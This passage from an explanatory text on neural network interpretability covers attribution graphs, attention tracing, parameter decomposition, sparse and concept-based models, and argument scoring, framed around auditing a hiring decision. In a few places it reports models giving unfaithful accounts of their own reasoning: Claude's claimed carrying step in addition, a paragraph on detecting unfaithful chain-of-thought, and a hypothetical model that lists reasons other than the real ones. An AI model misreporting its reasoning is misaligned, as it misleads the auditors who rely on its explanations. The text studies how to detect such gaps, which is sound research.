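The number on the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all the direct routes between the two. The target's input is the sum of its incoming links, and it becomes active if that sum is above its threshold. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.2.

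In the hiring table, the number on a link corresponds to the 0.54 that experience added to the applicant's total for the senior post. The connection strength is more like a decision weight, but it depends partly on the frozen attention shares, so it can change from one prompt to the next.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked out the state first.

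In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both promote "Austin". The researchers checked this in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento".

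The graph has two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin", one through "Texas" and one direct. Both contribute to the answer at once, whereas in a tree only one route could affect the result. A tree that first identifies the state and then looks up its capital would therefore leave out the direct route. The California swap shows that the route through "Texas" can control the answer, but not what share of the original answer came from it, partly because researchers often have to push features harder than the model normally does.

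The middle step also appears in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built graphs for 100 similar questions and found features for the state or country in 99 of them. Suppressing those features lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it.

*MicroLens* (2026) repeated the Dallas test on the larger Gemma-3-4B. The state became readable before the capital in 92% of cases, typically at layer 23 of 34, compared with layer 27 for the capital. Swapping the state at the city name's position usually produced the new state's capital, provided the swap came before the model copied the state to the end of the prompt. These results are good evidence that the model identifies the state before the capital, evidence that a fitted surrogate cannot provide.

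### Adding 36 and 59

Addition fits a tree much less well. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another set computes that the sum ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Neither set is enough to determine the answer alone, but together they give 95.

Invented scores show how this works:

| Possible answer | From the estimate | From the last digit | Total |
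|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 92 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 95 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The estimate alone would make 92 the most likely answer, while the last digit fits both 85 and 95. Neither path depends on the other's result, so there is no first test and no branch. The model also doesn't carry a 1, although the explanation it generates when asked how it got the answer includes that step.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths separately. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9, while the tens digit stayed the same. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The tests support the broad two-path structure, but it doesn't predict every output.

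A tree could still give the right sums, but as with parity, changing any one digit changes the answer. A tree that tested one digit at a time would therefore need 10,000 leaves to cover all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. It would have high fidelity wherever the model adds correctly, but it wouldn't be faithful to how the model computes the sum.

The graph also shows why the model needs an intermediate step. A single feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose one feature detected a sum of 5 by being active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The input totals for those two pairs add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers appear in the same positions. If the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The intermediate step avoids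 this with lookup features, each of which responds to a narrow combination such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

These lookup features also work outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. An auditor who had named the feature after seeing it only in sums would not have expected to find it in a citation.

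### What a tree would show and a graph does not

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied, not only in addition. Some computations also contain something like a branch. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also feed into the calculation of 27. This resembles a layered weighting, but the features keep promoting 9, whereas a decision tree would switch off the unused branch.

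A graph also covers only one prompt. In a joint review, researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

More seriously for an audit, the graphs leave out inactive features. A decision tree records failed tests, so a rejected applicant can see "licence: no". A model might reject the same applicant because a "licence" feature stayed off, and the graph would not show this. Ameisen and colleagues met this problem when studying how Claude declines to answer. Its "can't answer" features are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To find out why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan, the researchers had to compare it with a question about an invented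 person, Michael Batkin. An auditor could likewise compare an application with a near-copy, but would need to guess which detail to change.

In principle, researchers could avoid the one-prompt limit by reading the connection strengths that stay the same across prompts. This worked for addition, where most connections made sense once Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on addition problems. Their smaller 18-layer research model still had 2,931 prominent features for two-digit sums, though. Outside such narrow areas, many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect on real text and make the other connections harder to interpret.

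### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

Several other measurements help explain the low success rate:

- Matching outputs: without the corrections for one prompt, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. This test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest tokens.
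- Rebuilding activations: the average error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, despite the larger dictionary used for Haiku.
- Unexplained influence: in one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to words in the prompt. The other 39% started at error terms, which nobody can interpret.
- Human work: a trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it.

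When a user sent Claude a request for malware with scrambled spelling, error terms made up almost all of the graph at the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. An auditor would especially want to examine unusual inputs like this one.

Pruning makes graphs readable but reduces what they cover. Completeness here means the share of the input to the important parts of the graph that comes from features still in it. For one prompt asking for an acronym, the trade-off was:

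| Parts left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could check a 27-part version in an afternoon, but it leaves out 42% of the input. The simplified diagrams in the papers are even smaller, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how complete they are.

The graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well over short distances. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. Over many layers, the replacement model's response to a change drifts from the original model's, especially in size. The case studies also used lenient tests. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features, checked whether the effects went in the right direction, and used the layer where the effect was largest. This evidence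 supports the main routes in a diagram much better than the exact numbers on its links.

### Why the model attends where it does

Freezing attention hides some of the most important decisions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to the letter B, but not why it chose that letter over A or C. If an employer asked a model to choose between "(A) shortlist" and "(B) reject", the graph could similarly fail to show why the model chose one over the other.

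Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly solved this. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in each attention module, scores how strongly one position should draw on another. The researchers split that score into pairs of features:

score = Σ a(i) × b(j) × m(i, j)

Here a(i) is the activation of feature i at the position that receives information, b(j) is the activation of feature j at the position that supplies it, and m(i, j) is how strongly the head responds to that pair. The full formula also has constants and error terms. Because the formula multiplies the activations, the weight on one feature depends on the other, which creates something like layered weighting within a single step.

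In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on option B. Adding those features to a wrong option could shift the model's answer. But error terms prevented the researchers from fully tracing how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

In another case, a sensible-looking decision tree could mislead. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" for red. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads responded when the stated colour fitted the banana and others when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of bananas and then compared it with the one in the question, which are the steps an obvious tree would show. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without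 clear signs that the model first worked out the sum.

The method produces a lot to read. With 100 active features at each of two positions, one attention head has 10,000 feature pairs. The method also explains the raw scores better than it explains the final attention shares, because each share depends on how one position's score compares with the scores of all the other positions in the text.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces attention in a single run of the original model, without a replacement model. When the researchers posed the task about whether "Mary" or "John" receives the drink in several languages, the model used some of the same components across languages, but the signals passing between them differed. A trace may therefore not hold for a translation of the same question.

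### Other groups, automation and benchmarks

Anthropic released its circuit tracing tools to the public in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Several groups then reproduced many of the findings on small open models, and users had built more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that also handles images, but human experts still had to work out the final circuit.

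Much of the recent work tries to automate that last stage. Patel and colleagues had a language model describe each feature and sort the features into groups, which cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 features and 61 cents for one of about 585. In the capital questions, the groups included the correct state or country in 97 of 100 cases. In another test, a model read a group's description and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. It was right 81% of the time for machine-made groups and 67% for human-made groups of roughly the same size.

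That comparison measures how well the descriptions fit the groups, but it doesn't test whether the groups reflect the computation. Researchers know more about the structure in arithmetic, but the automatic labels were too coarse to show it. Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a model choose ten for human review, and judged two of the ten interesting.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. *ADAG* (2026) groups parts by their patterns of influence, then has one language model propose a label for each group and another score the label. Automated labeling saves people time, but it can't recover anything the replacement model doesn't capture.

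To compare methods for finding circuits, researchers need benchmarks with known answers. The capital questions nearly meet this need, because anyone can name the state in the middle step. For most behaviour nobody knows the right circuit, so researchers test whether a proposed circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour disappears without it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and others which found that scores on these tests depend heavily on small details of how researchers switch parts off.

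The hiring procedure shows why. The applicant for the senior post has a total of 0.71, of which experience contributes 0.54. Setting experience to zero leaves 0.17, below the threshold of 0.5, so experience seems essential. But if the researcher replaces it with the average applicant's score, say 0.7, experience contributes 0.42, the total is 0.59, and the applicant still gets onto the shortlist. Both tests are reasonable, but they give opposite answers. A benchmark score for a circuit therefore means little unless readers know how parts were removed, and they need to know the baseline to interpret a weight.

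### Splitting up the parameters themselves

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which may compute things differently from the original. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the original model's parameters into simple components. Because the parameters stay the same for every prompt, a good decomposition could also help produce a readable account of everything the model does, which is the most ambitious version of the claim.

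*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one such method, which looks for components that add up to the original network, are simple, and are needed only a few at a time. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, so the method didn't scale. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it cheaper by splitting each matrix of parameters separately:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

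Each term is a subcomponent that detects one pattern, v, in its input and writes one pattern, u, to its output. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has four parameters but is a single subcomponent. It adds its two inputs and sends the total to both outputs.

The latest version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. For each position in a text, a second network estimates how important each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant ones in many combinations and checks that the model's output barely changes. The quantity it minimises has five terms, each multiplied by a constant:

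- the damage from the most harmful combination that a search can find
- the damage from random combinations
- the total importance assigned, which keeps the number of parts in use low
- an extra penalty for parts that are important on many inputs, which encourages training to split them into simpler ones
- the size of whatever the subcomponents leave out of the original parameters.

The search for harmful combinations guards against overlooking parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes every supposedly unused part at once would miss them. Removing either one alone changes the output by 5, which shows that both are in use.

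Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and needed an average of 205 at each position. Most responded to recognisable categories of text. The method also found attention subcomponents that had specific roles and were spread over several heads. As a further test, the researchers edited the parameters by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

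The remaining gap is still large:

| What the researchers kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the rest weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it predicted text equally well. When the researchers kept only the parts marked as important, which are the parts an auditor would want to read, the model predicted text only as well as it had less than an eighth of the way through training.

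The decomposition also fails under a determined search for harmful removals. The KL divergence, which measures disagreement with the original, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance wouldn't be desirable, but a rise this steep suggests that some parts marked as unnecessary do matter in combination. The decomposition used fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method had its usual training objective. That clear advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched, although transcoders adapted more narrowly to the objective they were trained on.

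### Reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens

Each attribution graph explains one token, but the model may start forming a decision much earlier in the text. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a different planned word at that point made the model end the line with it 70% of the time. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which retests the finding on open models, also notes that they didn't report how strongly they had intervened.

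Modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the method takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of tens of words. With one graph per token and one to two hours per graph, a chain of thought of 2,000 tokens would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours, or roughly one to two years of full-time work. Labelling the graphs automatically at 61 cents each would instead cost about $1,200, but graphs grow with the length of the text, so the actual cost would be higher. Someone would also have to combine the 2,000 graphs into one account.

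The graphs would also have to be linked across the written text, because the model reads its own earlier tokens. A graph for the final answer might show that it depended on the word "unlicensed" in the reasoning, but explaining why the model wrote that word takes another graph, which may lead to a still earlier word. If each of ten steps had the one-in-four chance of a satisfying explanation that Lindsey and colleagues report, and the chances were independent, all ten steps would be explained about once in a million attempts. The chances probably aren't independent, but long chains still need a different approach.

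One way to estimate how much a sentence in the model's reasoning affects its decision is to replace the sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and count the answers. If the model shortlists an applicant in 80 of 100 continuations with the original sentence and 50 of 100 with a replacement, the original raised the chance of shortlisting by 30 percentage points, which is something like a decision weight. But if two sentences both mention the missing licence, replacing either one may change nothing, as with the "either" rule for licences and references. Checking every pair of sentences for this overlap would take 4,950 comparisons in a chain of 100 sentences, each with many continuations.

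Replacing sentences measures the effect of the written text but doesn't show what happens inside the model as it writes. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens in the reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence, so that researchers can look for differences between the written steps and the internal ones. Tracing only selected tokens keeps the work manageable, but it could miss a consideration that acted only at other tokens. The graphs also come from a transcoder-based replacement model, so they can miss whatever its features fail to capture.

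## Models built so that their reasoning can be read

Every method described above starts with a model trained only to perform well. The alternative is to train a model to be readable from the start. This works for many decisions based on tables of data. For language, researchers have so far built readable networks only at very small scale, or made only the last step of a larger model readable.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

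A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If the explanation always matched what the original model computes, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original.

This argument doesn't cover every kind of explanation. The exact trees derived from small networks match the network on every input, although most are no easier to read. A trace of a single decision can also be correct without replacing the model. The argument does hold for simple rules that summarise a complicated model, such as J-Miner's scorecards, and those are the explanations an auditor would most want.

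*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends using a model simple enough to read in the first place, but only for high-stakes decisions, where it warns that a single false positive may be too many. Handwriting recognition and online advertising don't need such a model.

In the AIhub interview from August 2026, Rudin says her work on New York's power grid taught her that simple models need not be less accurate, though many people assume they must be. The records were messy, with some dating back to the 1880s, and a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power company's engineers could read them and point out problems in the models and the data, and accuracy then rose well above the black box's. This is only one case, but it shows how being able to read a model can make it more accurate.

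Rudin and her collaborators have also proved that, under general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Loan data are noisy because whether someone repays depends partly on events that no application form records. This noise makes it hard to tell good models apart. For example, a test on 1,000 borrowers measures an accuracy of 80% only to within about 2.5 percentage points either way.

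Statisticians call the set of equally good models for a dataset the Rashomon set. Suppose job applicants with long experience nearly always have good references. A rule that gives experience a weight of 0.6 and references 0.3 will then make almost the same decisions as a rule with those weights swapped. The employer can pick whichever rule is simpler or fairer, but the chosen weights describe only that rule. Rudin recommends checking whether experience matters in all, some or none of the good models to learn whether it matters in general.

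Her examples are loans, criminal risk and healthcare, where the data usually come in tables. Text does not come in tables, and J-Miner's scorecards worked much worse with words from the text than with internal variables. The argument from noise is also weaker for some language tasks, such as predicting which quotation mark closes a string in a computer program, where the answer is certain. Nobody has written a short, readable rule that produces fluent text, so researchers have tried to make neural networks more readable.

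### Networks with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the parameters to zero. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, kept only the largest parameters in each matrix. They kept fewer as training went on, until about one parameter in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons.

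The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it, and froze every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which is roughly an 86% probability on the right answer.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

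1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and ignore the text in between.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
4. A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative signal makes it predict a single one.

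The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Written as a decision tree, it would be a single test. The circuit alone does the task almost perfectly, and removing it makes the network perform badly. Unlike an attribution graph, the diagram also shows why the model attends where it does. However, the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network.

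A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If each bracket counts as 1, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting behaviour on inputs that nobody had used to build the explanation is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram.

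Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. Widening the sparse models while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed improved both their performance and their readability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note from the same project, calls this "a terrible cost". Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way. Their models stayed readable only up to tens of millions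 of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still described that limit as a challenge in November 2026.

Interpreting these models also takes a lot of human work. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

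One way to avoid the cost is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for quotation-mark type from double to single and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

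### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

The pruning program looks for a circuit that gets the right answers, but the full model may get them in a different way. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and results on the third were mixed. Several circuits misrepresented the model even though they looked readable.

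In one test, Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that did an absurd task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore create a mechanism just by choosing which parts to remove.

Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every example used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so matching the gender of the first name gave the same answer as choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Pruning often found a circuit that chose the opposite of the second name and was nearly always wrong on those sentences.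 A surrogate that tests for membership of a professional association instead of a licence makes the same kind of error.

Drori's version may exaggerate the problem. He replaced the removed parts with zeros, whereas the OpenAI team used averages, and he suspects that averages would give more faithful circuits. Those circuits would also be larger, with around 100 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". He stresses that his results show a flaw in the pruning and are weak evidence about sparse training itself. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggests removing random or deliberately harmful combinations of parts, as Bushnaq and colleagues do.

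*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) avoided pruning by studying one parameter at a time. The researchers set a parameter to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short tests for when the parameter matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To pass, a test had to meet two thresholds: restoring the parameter only where the test was true had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the test was false could undo at most 25%. The test also had to work on new text.

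| Model | Nonzero parameters with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly makes individual parameters more readable, but most of them still have no reliable description. The share that can be reliably described may be higher than measured, because the tests could examine only nearby tokens and couldn't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". But a description of when a parameter matters leaves out what it contributes.

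An approach that takes less compute limits how many neurons are active at once without restricting the connections between them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 can be active at each position. When another model used short descriptions of neurons to predict whether they were active, it was right 86.6% of the time. The figure was 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, and guessing would give 50%.

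For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. When the researchers removed those 11, "eat" kept 20% of its probability, so other neurons can partly substitute for them. The researchers estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to maintain performance. This overhead is small compared with that of removing connections, but the attention modules remain as hard to read as before.

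This model also allows a rare test of the tools behind attribution graphs, because its true units are known. Korznikov and colleagues compared what each neuron in one layer adds to the model's internal state with the closest feature each tool found. The average match was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, where 1 is perfect. Transcoders are therefore the better choice for attribution graphs, but they recovered the units only approximately, even in a model designed to have clean ones.

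### Named concepts with visible weights

A concept bottleneck model makes a decision in two steps. A network first scores the input on concepts that people have named, and a simple formula then combines the scores. In the hiring example, the network would read the application and score the applicant's experience, references and written test, and the formula would combine those scores using the employer's table of weights.

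Anyone can read and correct the second step. Suppose a recruiter thinks the references deserve 0.9 instead of 0.5. References have a weight of 0.3 for the junior post, so the total rises by 0.12, from 0.43 to 0.55, and the applicant gets onto the shortlist. The first step stays opaque, because the table doesn't show how the network produced the 0.5.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these models can lose accuracy when their list of named concepts leaves out something the task requires. A designer can add an extra channel for what the list misses, but then part of the decision is unreadable.

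A subtler problem is leakage, in which a concept's score includes information that doesn't belong under its name. Suppose the employer's past decisions favoured local applicants, and address isn't on the list. Training the network to reproduce those decisions could raise local applicants' references score from 0.5 to 0.7, adding 0.06 to their totals for either post. The references score would then partly reflect address, even though the table would still show three sensible considerations and changing the score would still affect the total exactly as the table indicates.

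A network can therefore pass a test of causal faithfulness despite leakage. To find leakage, an auditor could check whether the network's scores differ by address for applicants whose references people had rated equally. Designers can reduce it by training the first step separately, on human scores, so that the final decision does not influence the concepts.

Language models need much longer lists of concepts, and *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to build them this way. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. An automatic system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. The model also has a much larger set of unnamed concepts, which it learned without labels. Just before the model chooses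 a word, it splits its internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The score for a word y is then

score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + contribution of unnamed concepts + contribution of the remainder

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ and W_y are learned lists of numbers for the concept and the word. The product Kᵢ · W_y is the same for every text, so it is a decision weight. If "Mediterranean cuisine" had an activation of 0.8 and a weight of 2.5 for the word "olive", it would add 2.0 to that word's score. The last step works like a separate scorecard for each word in the vocabulary.

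The named concepts, unnamed concepts and remainder would add up exactly even if the concepts were meaningless, because the remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 0.5, the unnamed ones 3 and the remainder 0.5, the figure would be 87.5%, but a person could read only an eighth of the total.

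The concept names are only fairly reliable. A language model rated how well each name fitted the words its concept promotes most, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. To limit leakage, the researchers replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels early in training, then gradually let the model use its own scores.

Steerling-8B has another advantage for measuring weights. It was trained to fill in blanks in a great many texts, so a blank is a natural baseline for measuring how much a word in the prompt mattered. An ordinary language model has no such baseline.

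The readable part takes up 4% of the parameters, and in experiments with smaller models it caused a small loss of performance that didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But the readable part is only the last step, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The readable part could show that "professional qualifications" favoured the word "shortlist", but not how the layers below had evaluated the qualifications.

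### A decision tree as the last layer

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2021) puts a decision tree at the end of a network that classifies images. The network's last layer has one list of parameters for each category. The method groups categories with similar lists, such as cat and dog, then groups the groups until it has a tree. Each branch gets the average of the lists below it. At each fork, the method compares the image's features with each branch's list and turns the results into probabilities. Further training then improves the network's choices at the forks.

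| Images | Original network | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 94.97% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 75.92% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 64.13% | 64.23% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 77.23% | 76.60% |

The tree loses almost no accuracy. The gain on CIFAR-100 comes mostly from the extra training, since the original network reached 76.96% after the same training without using the tree.

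However, the tree multiplies the probabilities along every path, rather than following only one, and picks the category with the highest result. Suppose the first fork gives "vehicle" 0.55 and "animal" 0.45. If the vehicle branch splits evenly between car and truck, each gets 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. If the animal branch gives "cat" 0.9, cat gets 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and wins, although the first fork favoured vehicles. Comparing every path makes the tree more accurate, but an auditor has to check every branch that might have won.

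The names of the forks are also guesses. The researchers named each fork by searching WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, for the narrowest term that covers all the categories below the fork. But the network groups things by appearance. It may put birds near planes because both appear against the sky, and WordNet has no noun for that grouping. Everything before the last layer, including how the network recognises fur or wheels, remains opaque.

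Wan and colleagues tested whether the trees help people find mistakes. Participants saw three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and had to say which. They were right in 237 of 600 cases when they saw the tree's intermediate decisions, and in 87 of 600 when they saw heat maps of the important pixels. Guessing would give about 200 correct answers, so the tree helped only slightly. This is partly because the researchers hid the final decision, where about 37% of the errors occur.

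In another test, participants classified very blurred images with help from two models that disagreed. They sided with the tree 52% of the time, although it was right in only 30% of cases. The researchers count this as a gain in trust, but it is a warning for auditors, because people found the tree's steps convincing even when its answer was wrong.

### Arguments with scores that a user can change

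A language model can also supply the considerations while a fixed formula makes the decision. The model lists arguments for and against a claim, such as "this applicant should be on the shortlist", and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. One common formula, DF-QuAD, first combines the arguments on each side:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the supporting arguments. The same calculation for the opposing arguments gives A. If b is the claim's starting score, the final score is

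b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A, and b − b(A − S) otherwise.

Suppose the claim starts at 0.5 and needs at least 0.5 to succeed. The model assigns a strength of 0.6 to one supporting argument, long experience, and strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 to two opposing arguments, a weak written test and a short stay in the last job. The combined strength of the opposing arguments is A = 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, which exceeds the supporting strength by 0.1. The final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the claim is rejected.

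The applicant can object that the last job was a fixed-term contract. If a reviewer agrees and lowers that argument from 0.4 to 0.1, A falls to 0.55. The score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the applicant is shortlisted. Few explanations of a black box allow this kind of correction, because changing the explanation normally has no effect on the decision.

Arguments can also support or oppose other arguments, which produces a tree. Every argument in this tree counts, unlike in a decision tree, where only a single path is followed.

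An auditor can read the whole formula, but not how the language model produced the arguments and their strengths. An applicant's address might push the model's output towards rejection, while the model lists a weak test and a short stay as the reasons. The formula would then correctly calculate a rejection from those reasons, much as the J-Miner reader chose variables to fit its verdict. Correcting one score also leaves the model unchanged, so it may make the same mistake with the next applicant. To check whether the listed arguments are the real ones, an auditor has to change details of the application and see whether the strengths change as they should.

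## Measuring decision weights from a model's choices

Researchers can estimate decision weights without looking inside a model or redesigning it. They vary the considerations in a case, record what the model chooses, and calculate which weights best account for the choices. The weights can predict choices well within the range of cases tested, but many different mechanisms could produce the same weights.

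### A method first used on people

Psychologists developed this method, which they call policy capturing, to study human judgment. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) traces much of this research to Hammond's work on how clinicians use the information available to them.

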